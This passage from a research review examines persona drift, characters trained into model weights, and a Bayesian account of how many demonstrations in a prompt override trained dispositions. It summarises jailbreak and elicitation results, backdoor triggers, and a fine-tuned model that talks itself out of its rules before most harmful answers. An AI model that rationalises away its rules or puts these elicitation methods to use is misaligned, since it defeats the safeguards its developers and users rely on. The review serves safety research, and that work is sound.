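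Lu and colleagues' models moved away from the default, while Luz de Araujo and colleagues' models moved back towards it. Both results make sense if a model's persona depends heavily on the user's latest request, since recipes and travel plans are typical work for an assistant. But the characters also faded in interviews about themselves, so this can't be the whole explanation. Another possible cause is that the system prompt makes up a shrinking share of the context as a conversation grows, and the model may give it less attention. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) attributes this hypothesis to a 2024 study by Kenneth Li and colleagues, which found substantial drift within eight rounds. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) adds that the study had Llama 2 70B talk to itself. In the longer experiment, the prompts stayed in the context throughout, because even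 the longest conversation fitted easily within each model's limit.

Coding sessions may also be more prone to drift than Lu and colleagues' short conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations as coding agents in long sessions. Many drifted from their assistant persona, mainly in their tone and how they described themselves. Some drifted almost immediately and others after tens of steps, while one hardly changed. Compaction, in which software replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary, did not reliably restore the persona. The summary may keep traces of the text that caused the drift, or it may fail to bring back the assistant's manner.

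### Characters trained into the weights

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) compared characters set by a prompt with the same characters set by training. They described each of 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones, in about ten first-person statements. They then trained each character into Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

In the first stage of training, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts in character, with the statements in its system prompt. The small model answered the same prompts normally. Maiya and colleagues then used DPO to train the small model, without the system prompt, to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. In the second stage, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on both.

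The characters were tested on 500 ordinary prompts, each with one of eight added instructions, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." A separate classifier then predicted the character from each answer. The prompted characters frequently reverted to the usual helpful assistant. The trained characters were the easiest to recognise on average. Characters produced by steering the activations held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen.

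This test mixes two kinds of instruction. Several tell the model to answer in the way that feels most like itself, or as it normally would. If training has made sarcasm the model's normal manner, a sarcastic answer follows these instructions. It shows that training changed the default persona, which is what Maiya and colleagues set out to test, but not that the persona resists an instruction to stop. Other instructions call for a neutral tone or the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and a sarcastic answer disobeys them. Maiya and colleagues report the average over all eight instructions, which does not show how strongly the persona resists.

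The comparison also gives the trained characters an advantage unrelated to where the character is stored. They learned from a larger model playing the character, whereas the prompted characters relied on the small model's own ability to play it. This matters even more in a comparison of coherence, because the larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, was also the judge. It chose the trained characters' answers over the prompted ones 89.2% of the time for Llama and 93.4% for Qwen, but only 56.5% for Gemma. Maiya and colleagues noticed that Gemma exaggerated its prompted characters less than the other two models did. Prompted characters are therefore not always shallow, and some of the difference may come from small models exaggerating them.

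Maiya and colleagues provide better evidence that training changes more than surface style. They had the models choose between two traits at a time, from a set of about 150, and act on the choice without naming it. Training made the models favour the intended traits and avoid opposite ones, although the statements had described only the desired behaviour. After training for the loving character, the three models' rankings of the traits also became much more alike, with their average correlation rising from 0.44 to 0.87.

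Another test replaced the contrary instruction with contrary behaviour earlier in the conversation. The original model answered the first question in its usual voice, and the trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more." The table gives the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
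| Both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

After the first stage alone, a single answer from the ordinary assistant was often enough to bring the assistant persona back. The second stage made the character much more stable, perhaps because it included multi-turn conversations, or because the reflections described the character in more detail. Maiya and colleagues did not test prompted characters this way, and a single turn is weak evidence about long conversations.

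*Point of Order* (2025) compares drift in prompted and fine-tuned models that play particular speakers in simulated civic meetings. It scored how recognisably each turn belonged to its speaker. Between early and late turns, this score changed by an average of 0.128 for models with only a prompt and 0.080 for fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning reduced the drift in 12 of 18 comparisons, which is weak evidence on its own, since chance would produce at least 12 about one time in eight. The largest differences are more persuasive. In one set of meetings, the scores of prompted GPT models fell by 0.448 and 0.383, while those of the fine-tuned versions changed by +0.127 and −0.034.

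Several fine-tuned speakers became more recognisable as the meeting went on. According to the paper, this happened because the growing transcript looked increasingly like the transcripts in the training data. A long context can therefore strengthen a trained character rather than weaken it if the conversation resembles the training, much as a familiar template brings out behaviour learned with that template.

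Training a persona earlier might make it more stable. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) trained an assistant persona from the first token of pre-training, and the resulting models did best at choosing answers that complied with their constitution, a document describing how the model should behave. However, choosing among four answers is easier than staying in character when a prompt encourages the model to break it.

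### Reminding a model of its character

Further training can override a trained character, and a developer might then try to restore it with a prompt. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this in *It's Just a Small Weapon* with gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They trained it to follow a constitution of five rules, including avoiding harm, being honest and favouring America. After this training, the model almost always preferred American companies, even without the constitution in its prompt.

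They then used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers to requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 training steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%. The trained character slowed this change but did not prevent it. Models with the character reached 60% at step 60 and had caught up with the original by step 120.

Neither putting the constitution back into the prompt nor starting the model's reasoning with a reminder of it brought the rate of harmful answers close to its earlier level. Safety prompts had worked far better after maths training, which, unlike this training, did not reward harmful answers.

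Another possible cause is that the models with the trained character had learned to argue that their rules did not apply. They did so in their reasoning before 92% of their harmful answers, for instance by calling a home-made knife "just a small weapon". The original model, after the same reinforcement learning, did so before only 34% of its harmful answers. A model that has learned to argue this way can probably do the same when the rule is in its prompt.

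## A Bayesian account: training sets the prior, context supplies evidence

A prompt can undo some rounds of training much more fully than others. A safety prompt restored most of Llama 2's refusals after maths training, but reminding gpt-oss-20b of its constitution did not bring its rate of harmful answers close to the earlier level. Bayesian statistics can put training and context on the same scale. Training sets the prior, which is the probability of a behaviour before the model reads anything, and the context is evidence for or against that behaviour.

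### Inferring what produced a text

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) used this idea to explain why in-context learning works. A short biography usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. Recognising a biography helps a model predict the next words, so pre-training teaches it to infer what kind of document it is processing. The same ability helps with a prompt that says Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". The model infers the rule behind the examples and continues with "Polish". It has selected one of many rules learned in pre-training rather than learning a new one.

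Xie and colleagues call the hidden source of a text its concept, θ. The model's prediction is an average over all the concepts it knows, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | θ, prompt) × P(θ | prompt)

They proved that the concept behind the examples comes to dominate this sum as the number of examples n grows. For each rival concept θ, the proof takes the average log likelihood ratio per example between θ and the true concept θ*:

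r(θ) = (1/n) × ln[P(prompt | θ) / P(prompt | θ*)]

The examples multiply the rival concept's weight relative to the true concept by e^(n × r(θ)). If r(θ) converges to a negative value, this factor shrinks towards zero as n grows.

The proof applies to an artificial setting in which hidden Markov models (simple random processes that move between unseen states and emit tokens) generate all the documents, and the language model has learned their statistics perfectly. The demonstrated concept must have occurred in training. It must also be distinguishable, meaning that the evidence within each example outweighs the confusion caused by stringing unrelated examples together (a real biography doesn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi"). *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

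Xie and colleagues also trained small models on synthetic documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the training data contained only one concept or when the prompts came from concepts absent from training. If a disposition works like a concept, a context can select a character or habit that the model has already learned, but cannot create a new one.

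### Adding evidence to a prior

Suppose a model has only two possible behaviours, a target T that the context demonstrates and a default D. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the target after the model has read a context C:

P(T | C) = P(C | T) × P(T) / P(C)

The same rule holds for D. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(C), and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

posterior log odds = prior log odds + ln[P(C | T) / P(C | D)]

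The last term is the log likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the target behaviour explains the context than the default does. If the context consists of n independent demonstrations, each r times as likely under the target behaviour as under the default, and p is the prior probability of the target, then

posterior log odds = ln(p / (1 − p)) + n × ln r

If the target behaviour has a prior of 0.001 and each demonstration is three times as likely under that behaviour as under the alternative, the log odds start at −6.9 and rise by ln 3, or about 1.1, with each demonstration. The log odds become positive at the seventh demonstration, which is the crossover point. If further training cuts the prior to 0.000001, the log odds start at −13.8 and become positive at the thirteenth demonstration.

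| Demonstrations | Probability of target, prior 0.001 | Probability of target, prior 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 6 | 42% | 0.07% |
| 7 | 69% | 0.2% |
| 12 | 99.8% | 35% |
| 13 | 99.9% | 61% |

The user therefore needs only six more demonstrations to elicit the behaviour when it is a thousand times rarer, and about six more after another thousandfold cut. A test without demonstrations would probably not reveal the difference, since both models would almost always show the default behaviour.

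Training could instead change how strongly the demonstrations count as evidence for the target behaviour. If it makes them equally likely under both behaviours, r is 1 and ln r is 0, so the log odds stay at −6.9 however many demonstrations the user adds. Even a partial change can offer more protection than a lower prior. With the original prior of 0.001 and demonstrations only 1.1 times as likely under the target behaviour, it takes 73 examples for that behaviour to become more likely than not.

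*PICLe* (2024) uses the likelihood ratio to choose demonstrations of a persona. The method fine-tunes a copy of the model on statements that fit the persona. It then divides each candidate statement's probability under the copy by its probability under the original, and puts the statements with the highest ratios in the prompt.

Training data may also work as evidence. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as flawed code, can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) considers two explanations. One, which it calls the inference account, is that the examples are evidence of what kind of author would write them, and the model then predicts that kind of author everywhere. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* cautions that even if a trained model's predictions match Bayes' rule, the training process itself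 may not be Bayesian updating. The prior describes how the trained model behaves, and training may produce that behaviour by a quite different process.

### A scaling law for demonstrations

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this reasoning into a formula that researchers can fit to measurements. It predicts how probable the model will find the next demonstration after reading n of them:

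P(next) = [ρ₊ × P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋ × P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊ × P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋ × P₋^(Kn)]

Here ρ₊ is the prior probability of the demonstrated behaviour and ρ₋ that of the alternative. P₊ is the probability of a single demonstration under the demonstrated behaviour, and P₋ is its probability under the alternative. The efficiency coefficient K lets a demonstration count as more or less than one full piece of evidence. When K = 1, the log odds of the demonstrated behaviour are the same as in the worked example, where r = P₊ / P₋.

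The formula also gives the probabilities an experimenter would measure. If P₊ is 0.6, P₋ is 0.2 and ρ₊ is 0.001, the model assigns the first demonstration a probability of 20%. After seven demonstrations, the probability of the next one is 47%, and with many more it approaches 60%. It goes no higher because even certainty about the behaviour leaves the exact wording uncertain.

The efficiency coefficient makes a crossover point harder to interpret. If K were 0.5 in this example, the odds would pass even at the thirteenth demonstration, as they do when training cuts the prior to 0.000001. Researchers need the whole curve to tell the two cases apart, because a lower K makes the curve rise more slowly, while a lower prior only delays the rise.

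Arora and colleagues derived the law for a model that chooses among a fixed set of tasks, where the context affects the next prediction only by changing the probabilities of those tasks. They also assumed that all demonstrations are identical. Real demonstrations differ in length and in how informative they are, and a single K has to account for these differences.

They compared the law with three formulas that have no Bayesian derivation. Under the power law, the model's loss falls as a power of n. The bounded power law levels off at both ends, and the logistic law follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of n. The table gives each law's error, which is the root mean squared error divided by the average observed probability. The first two columns of results are for small models trained on synthetic data like that of Xie and colleagues.

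| Law | Synthetic, fitted to all points | Synthetic, predicted from first 5% of points | Seven released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.0274 | 0.0621 | 0.1675 |
| Bounded power | 0.0272 | 0.1138 | 0.1637 |
| Logistic | 0.0268 | 0.0814 | 0.1599 |
| Bayesian | 0.0279 | 0.0493 | 0.1628 |

On synthetic data, the Bayesian law best predicted the rest of a curve from its beginning. Its fitted priors were roughly equal, as expected, because the documents came from five sources in equal shares. K generally rose with the length of the demonstrations, as it should if longer ones carry more evidence.

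The seven released models were instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with between 1 and 405 billion weights. Arora and colleagues gave them demonstrations from reasoning tests, personality questionnaires and a set of harmful requests. The logistic law fitted best on average and beat the Bayesian law on all seven models. The Bayesian law fitted slightly better on average than the bounded power law, but only because of Gemma 7B, as the bounded law fitted the other six models better. Arora and colleagues therefore don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian. They also used the fitted priors to study post-training, which assumes that the parameters represent what the theory says they do, and a good fit alone can't establish that.

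The logistic law's success may be informative, because the Bayesian law adds the same amount to the log odds of the behaviour for each new demonstration, whereas an S-curve in the logarithm of n adds the same amount for each doubling of n. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) finds a pattern between the two in Llama-3.1-8B, where later demonstrations still help but count for less than independent evidence would.

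### Whether a low prior can protect a model

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, used similar arithmetic to prove a theorem about hostile prompts. They score every sentence for some behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

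Here α is the prior of the badly behaved part. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- α is greater than zero.
- The average score of the badly behaved part is at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt.
- The two parts stay distinguishable. However many sentences the badly behaved part has already produced, its next one adds on average more than β to the log likelihood ratio in its favour.

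Then for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and the number of sentences it needs is

(1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

As in the worked example, a lower prior lengthens the prompt only logarithmically, and stronger evidence per sentence shortens it. Wolf and colleagues estimated from experiments with Llama models that ln(1/α) lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives between two and seven sentences, even though the highest of these priors is only about one in 66 million.

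Wolf and colleagues tried the method on Llama 2 13B chat. They fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable, sampled sentences from it and used them as a prompt for the original. From their fit, they estimated the turning point at about three sentences, close to where the original began to misbehave. A default aligning prompt delayed the misbehaviour by about one sentence. This agrees with a second theorem, that under further assumptions the hostile prompt has to grow roughly in proportion to the aligning prompt. Under these assumptions, an aligning prompt supplies a finite amount of evidence that a user can outweigh. A third theorem covers conversations, where the model's own well-behaved replies also count as evidence, so the user needs more text in total.

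The estimated β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the model before post-training. Post-training may therefore have made bad behaviour rarer while making each sentence of it stronger evidence, which would undo some of the benefit. Wolf and colleagues present this as a conjecture. The fine-tuned copy was a stand-in for the badly behaved part, which nobody knows how to extract from a real model.

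The theorem needs a part of the model that behaves badly under every prompt and remains distinguishable throughout. Giving every possible text some probability, as a model does, is therefore not enough to satisfy the first assumption. If training made the two parts indistinguishable, the theorem would not apply, just as no number of demonstrations has any effect when the likelihood ratio is 1. The theorem also doesn't cover a separate filter that blocks bad outputs.

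Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, search for such prompts without a misbehaving copy. Their method, published in July 2026, works directly with the probabilities of the hidden tasks. In its simplest version, the model first generates thousands of long sequences from an empty prompt. The token frequencies in each sequence reveal one hidden task, and the tasks turn up as often as the prior says they should. The method then considers prompts of m tokens drawn at random with probabilities a(v), and gives each sampled task the weight

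(Σ a(v) × p(v))^m

where p(v) is the probability of token v under that task. This is the probability that the task would have produced such a prompt. The method adjusts a(v) to put more weight on tasks that lead to the behaviour it is looking for, and finally rounds the result to an actual prompt. The adjustment requires no further use of the language model, and the same samples serve for any target behaviour.

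This works exactly only for an idealised model that has learned perfect Bayesian prediction. Baker and colleagues tested it on small transformers trained on random sequences, comparing it with a standard search method that needs gradients from the model at every step. The results were mixed. When the task was to produce correctly nested brackets, a variant of their method found the best six-token prompt in every run for one type of sequence, but with 50-token prompts the standard method did as well or better. These results don't test whether the Bayesian account holds for chatbots, because the small models were trained so that it would hold for them.

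### Do models follow Bayes' rule?

If examples are independent draws from the same source, their order carries no information, and a Bayesian predictor ignores it. The predictor also can't learn from examples it generates itself, so generating some before it predicts should leave its prediction unchanged on average. This requirement is called the martingale property.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this property on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several GPT models. In one experiment, they gave each model 50 simulated coin flips and had it generate more. Most models, with GPT-4 as the main exception, stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor over 25 further flips, but more drifted out of it over 100. With numbers drawn from a normal distribution, all the models they compared except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the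 property even in short sequences. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, but note that they used small synthetic datasets.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models are not exactly Bayesian and measure how much this worsens their predictions. After 256 observations with two possible outcomes, Qwen2.5-7B needed only 0.020 bits more per prediction than an ideal Bayesian predictor, and the 14-billion-weight version needed 0.011 more. With four possible outcomes, the figures were 0.039 and 0.022. (Chlon and colleagues mixed each model's probabilities with a small uniform component, which rules out very large penalties for wrong predictions.) The models' predictions were also closer to Bayesian ones than to simple frequency counts, especially after few observations. These results suggest that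 Bayes' rule can be a useful approximation for simple, repeated observations, although, as *Learning Source Structure* (2026) notes, good average predictions alone don't establish that a model is Bayesian.

The approximation looks worse for the overrides in earlier sections. Mo and colleagues found that shuffled demonstrations generally protected against backdoors better than demonstrations grouped by class, although order shouldn't matter under the Bayesian account. In Xie and colleagues' synthetic models, rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

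Evidence also doesn't accumulate as the Bayesian account predicts. One of Mo and colleagues' neutral demonstrations worked almost as well as five against backdoors that made a model criticise particular topics. Five independent pieces of evidence should have changed the log odds about five times as much as one. The first demonstration may have worked mainly by changing the format of the prompt, or the later ones may have repeated its information.

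A model can also apply Bayes' rule explicitly in its written reasoning. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented worlds with eight classes of protein, gave models the prior and the exact probabilities of each experimental result, and asked for the posterior. The models' answers were far off after a few experiments when they didn't reason in writing, but modern models were nearly exact when they did. Gemini 2.5 Pro could handle a harder version once it could run code. But inferring a character from demonstrations is a different task, and a model that calculates probabilities correctly in its reasoning may still be swayed too much or too little by the examples in its prompt.

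Training can also change how strongly a model responds to evidence, as Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. They studied versions of Gemma 2 9B that received a user's earlier flight choices and then recommended one of three flights, without being told the user's preferences. The original model matched the ideal Bayesian recommendation about as often as random guessing would. A version fine-tuned on an ideal Bayesian assistant's recommendations matched it 84% of the time, and a version fine-tuned on the user's true choices matched it 69% of the time. All three versions received the same evidence in context, so a difference in priors alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

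### Instructions and templates

A demonstration is a sample of a behaviour, while an instruction such as "Do not cheat" is a statement about it. Bayes' rule can still apply to instructions if the model has learned which behaviours tend to go with which instructions, but there is no series of similar observations to count. Writing the same instruction twice wouldn't double the evidence, since a verbatim copy adds little information about the behaviour. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) applies the Bayesian formula to safety prompts combined with demonstrations and gives each demonstration its own likelihood term. Its theorem assumes that models update in this way, so it isn't evidence that they do.

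The account would be more useful if each instruction had a fixed strength that researchers could measure once and apply to other tasks. But telling o3 not to cheat had no effect when the task was to speed up a script, and a large effect when it was to play chess. An instruction's likelihood ratio can differ between tasks, but if researchers have to work it out from the result each time, the formula only describes the result and doesn't predict it.

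Templates are a more serious problem for this account. If fine-tuning changed only the prior, the difference in log odds between two fine-tuned versions of a model would be the same under every template, because the template would contribute the same evidence to both. Data from Lyu and colleagues' maths experiments can test this. The table shows the log odds of a harmful reply for models fine-tuned with the safety prompt, minus the log odds for models fine-tuned with the plain template.

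| Model | Difference when tested with the plain template | Difference when tested with the safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | −0.5 | +3.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +0.7 | +2.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | −0.2 | +1.4 |

The two columns should match, but they are far apart in all three models. Some mismatch is expected because the rates are averages over 400 varied requests. But a change in the prior alone can't make Llama safer under one template and more harmful under another.

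The account can accommodate this if training also changes the likelihoods. After maths training with the safety prompt, the prompt became evidence that a direct answer would follow. A backdoor is an extreme case. Zeng and colleagues found that most of its effect appears only when the trigger is present, so training has changed the prior a little and turned a meaningless token into overwhelming evidence. But if training can give any piece of text any strength as evidence, the account fits almost every result after the fact. Researchers can use it to make predictions only if they measure that strength in one experiment and apply it in another.

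Xie and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that the markers between examples are about equally likely under every concept. That assumption is probably close to true for a line break, but it fails for the markers in a chat template. These surround nearly every conversation in post-training and are rare elsewhere, so they are strong evidence for the assistant persona. A prior measured through a chat template therefore includes the template's evidence, and the measured prior can differ under another template even when the weights are the same.

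## Measuring the strength of a disposition by the context needed to reverse it

Under the Bayesian account, two models can both refuse almost every harmful request and still differ greatly in how close they are to complying. One way to measure this difference is to put demonstrations of compliance in the context and count how many it takes to change the model's behaviour. The crossover point, N*, is the number of demonstrations at which the probability of the demonstrated behaviour reaches 50%, or equivalently, its log odds reach zero.

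N* avoids floor and ceiling effects because it compares all models at the same midpoint. In practice, it is also roughly the amount of text a user needs to override the training.

### The belief dynamics model

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) derived a formula for N* in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, which they revised in March 2026. Their belief dynamics model gives the log odds of the demonstrated behaviour as

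log odds = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α)

Here b is the log odds with no demonstrations, which represents the prior, N is the number of demonstrations, and the constant γ sets how much evidence they supply. The first term covers activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the network's activations while it runs. In this term, m is the strength of the steering and a is the model's sensitivity to it. Without steering, m is zero and the term disappears.

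Bigelow and colleagues assume that the nth demonstration adds an amount of evidence to the log odds proportional to n^−α, because earlier studies had found that models' prediction errors fall as a power of the number of examples. The total evidence from N demonstrations is then roughly proportional to N^(1−α). If α were zero, every demonstration would add the same amount, as in the simplest Bayesian calculation. With α at 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N, so doubling it takes four times as many demonstrations.

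To find the crossover point, set the log odds to zero and solve for N:

γ × N^(1−α) = −(a × m + b)

N* = [−(a × m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

The formula applies only when a × m + b is negative. Otherwise the behaviour is already at least as likely as not without any demonstrations. (One earlier equation in the paper has the opposite signs, which would make demonstrations reduce the behaviour they show. The formulas here follow the final version of the model.)

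### Testing the formula

Bigelow and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions. Each set covers a trait that the model normally denies having: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism or the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asks whether the model would make a given statement. The answer that fits the trait is "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the rest, so a model can't match the trait just by always answering "Yes".

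The demonstrations were other questions from the same set, answered in keeping with the trait and formatted as chat turns. The researchers tested 25 numbers of demonstrations, from 0 to 128, with 100 random sequences for each. They calculated the probability of the answer that matched the trait directly from the model's scores for "Yes" and "No", then averaged it over the 100 sequences. They repeated this at many steering strengths.

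They fitted the four constants a, b, γ and α to the resulting 725 averages for each trait. To test the fit, they left out about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted the missing values from the rest. The table shows how closely predictions and measurements correlated. The paper gives a separate correlation for N* only for the three smaller models on the five main traits.

| Model and task | Correlation for behaviour | Correlation for N* |
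|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five disowned traits | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, same traits | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, same traits | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | – |
| Traits with a higher prior, such as interest in science | 0.87 | – |
| Flipped sentiment labels | 0.96 | – |

In the last task, the model labelled sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative after seeing demonstrations with swapped labels. The formula still fitted well, although the model needed many more demonstrations than for the personas.

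These are good results for a formula with four constants, but the test was fairly easy. The held-out data came from the same questions and the same numbers of demonstrations, with only the steering strength changed. The correlations are therefore evidence that the curve moves predictably under steering, but not that researchers could predict N* for a new behaviour or from a few short prompts. Many of the averages also lie on a long plateau close to 100%, where most S-shaped curves would fit. Correlation also doesn't measure consistent errors, so it would be perfect even if every predicted N* were twice the true value.

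### Strong priors and slow learning

As in Arora and colleagues' scaling law, a high crossover point can come from a strong prior or from slow learning. Suppose that α is 0.5 and there is no steering, so the log odds are b + γ × √N. Model A has b = −9 and γ = 1.5, and Model B has b = −6 and γ = 1. Both have a crossover point of 36, because (9 / 1.5)² and (6 / 1)² are equal. The table gives the log odds of the demonstrated behaviour, with the probability in brackets.

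| Demonstrations | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9.0 (0.01%) | −6.0 (0.25%) |
| 9 | −4.5 (1.1%) | −3.0 (4.7%) |
| 36 | 0.0 (50%) | 0.0 (50%) |
| 100 | +6.0 (99.8%) | +4.0 (98.2%) |

With no demonstrations, Model B shows the behaviour about twenty times as often as Model A, because Model A has a much stronger prior against it. But each demonstration has 1.5 times as much effect on Model A, so after 36 demonstrations the two models show the behaviour equally often. A researcher who reported only N* would therefore call the dispositions equally strong.

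The same problem arises when a developer compares a model before and after training. If training moves Model B's starting log odds from −6 to −12, N* rises from 36 to 144, and the behaviour becomes about four hundred times rarer in ordinary use. If training instead halves γ and leaves the starting log odds unchanged, N* also rises to 144, but the behaviour is as common as before. A good measurement of the behaviour with no demonstrations would tell the two cases apart.

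The real data show signs of this problem. Narcissism had a later crossover point than the other four traits, and small amounts of steering also affected it less. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations of narcissism may carry a weaker signal of the trait. If so, its high N* is poor evidence that post-training suppressed narcissism more strongly.

Llama-3.1-70B, by contrast, adopts the personas after only a few demonstrations. Its prior against them may be weaker than the 8B model's, or it may just recognise patterns more quickly. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024) favours the second explanation for a similar result. It plots how far a model's answers shift towards a persona as the prompt includes more statements describing it. Some curves flatten early, and the paper suggests that more sophisticated models can infer what the user wants from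 fewer statements. If that is right, N* would tend to fall as models improve, even if their trained dispositions stayed equally strong.

### Steering as a second scale

Activation steering can help separate the prior from the rate of learning. Bigelow and colleagues ran the model on questions followed by the answer that fits the trait, and on the same questions followed by the other answer. To get a steering vector, they subtracted the average activations in the second case from those in the first. They then added m times this vector to the activations at one layer.

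In the belief dynamics model, steering adds a × m to the log odds regardless of the context. It therefore acts like a change in the prior, whereas demonstrations add evidence. In the experiments, steering towards the trait moved the curve to the left, so fewer demonstrations were needed, and steering away from it moved the curve to the right.

A researcher can therefore also calculate the steering strength needed to reach 50% with no demonstrations, which is m = −b / a. If a is 2 for both models in the example, Model A needs a steering strength of 4.5 and Model B needs 3. By this measure Model A has the stronger disposition, which N* did not show.

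The comparison works only if the two models are equally sensitive to steering, or if the researcher measures the difference in sensitivity. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) introduced a measure of this sensitivity called steerability. As *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) explains, researchers subtract the model's score for the opposite answer from its score for the desired one, average this difference over many prompts, and plot the average against steering strength. Steerability is the slope of the best-fitting straight line. With only two possible answers, the difference in scores is the log odds, so the slope corresponds to a, and the line's height at zero steering corresponds to b.

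The relationship is linear only over a limited range. For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula held for steering strengths between −3 and 3 on three of the traits, and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the two kinds of nihilism. Under much stronger steering, the model's answers moved towards 50% even after many demonstrations. This complicates measuring a crossover, which is defined by the 50% level, because a model that steering has reduced to guessing can look like one whose disposition is evenly balanced. *Why Steering Works* (2026) also notes that the linear trend holds mainly for weak steering.

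Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain part of this breakdown. They proved that with extreme steering the model's output no longer depends on the prompt, because the added vector outweighs everything else. They also tested eleven models on concepts such as joy and evil, and found that the probability of the concept appearing in the output mostly followed an S-shaped curve, as in the belief dynamics model. But steering in either direction made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Near zero, this damage grows with the square of the steering strength, so it is small for weak steering but increases quickly as steering gets stronger.

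A steering vector may also change more than the trait it is meant to represent. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering towards sadness also affected how far a model registered anger in a story. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering raised the average score for the desired answer but moved 29% to 43% of individual samples the wrong way. Bigelow and colleagues also found cases, for instance with phi-4-mini-instruct, where steering had no clear effect. Steering is therefore useful for checking what N* means in a particular model, but one unit of steering isn't a standard measure across models. It also requires access to the model's activations, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

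### Matching the context

A fair comparison between models requires the same demonstrations, in the same order and chat format. Even then, the result may apply only to that kind of context. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked commercial models whether the narrator of a short story had acted wrongly, then replayed each conversation with one line of pushback from the user. Some lines stated the opposite opinion, while others only challenged the answer. They measured the effect of each line as how often the model changed its answer with the line present, minus how often it did so when they deleted only that line.

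Ten models ranked in much the same order across three lines that stated an opinion (an average correlation of 0.82), and across three polite challenges (0.88). But the order under an opinion was almost unrelated to the order under a challenge (−0.01). GPT-5 mini's rate of changed answers rose by 38.1 percentage points under a fairly confident opinion and by 4.7 under a mild challenge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7. Which of these models holds its position more firmly therefore depends on the kind of pressure. The same may well be true of demonstrations and instructions.

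An average N* will also depend on how many borderline questions the test contains, since pushback had an effect 37 to 40 points larger on stories where a model's own answers were nearly evenly divided than on those where it always gave the same answer. Averaging can also change the shape of the curve. If a model switches abruptly on every question, but after five demonstrations on some and fifty on others, the average rises slowly, so the fitted γ and α partly describe the mix of questions.

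#### Irrelevant text as a control

A trained habit can weaken simply because the context is longer. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from Tülu 3, whose training data are public. About 250 of its training examples reject a false claim about an invention, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to reject true claims in the same form too. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it answered that he did not.

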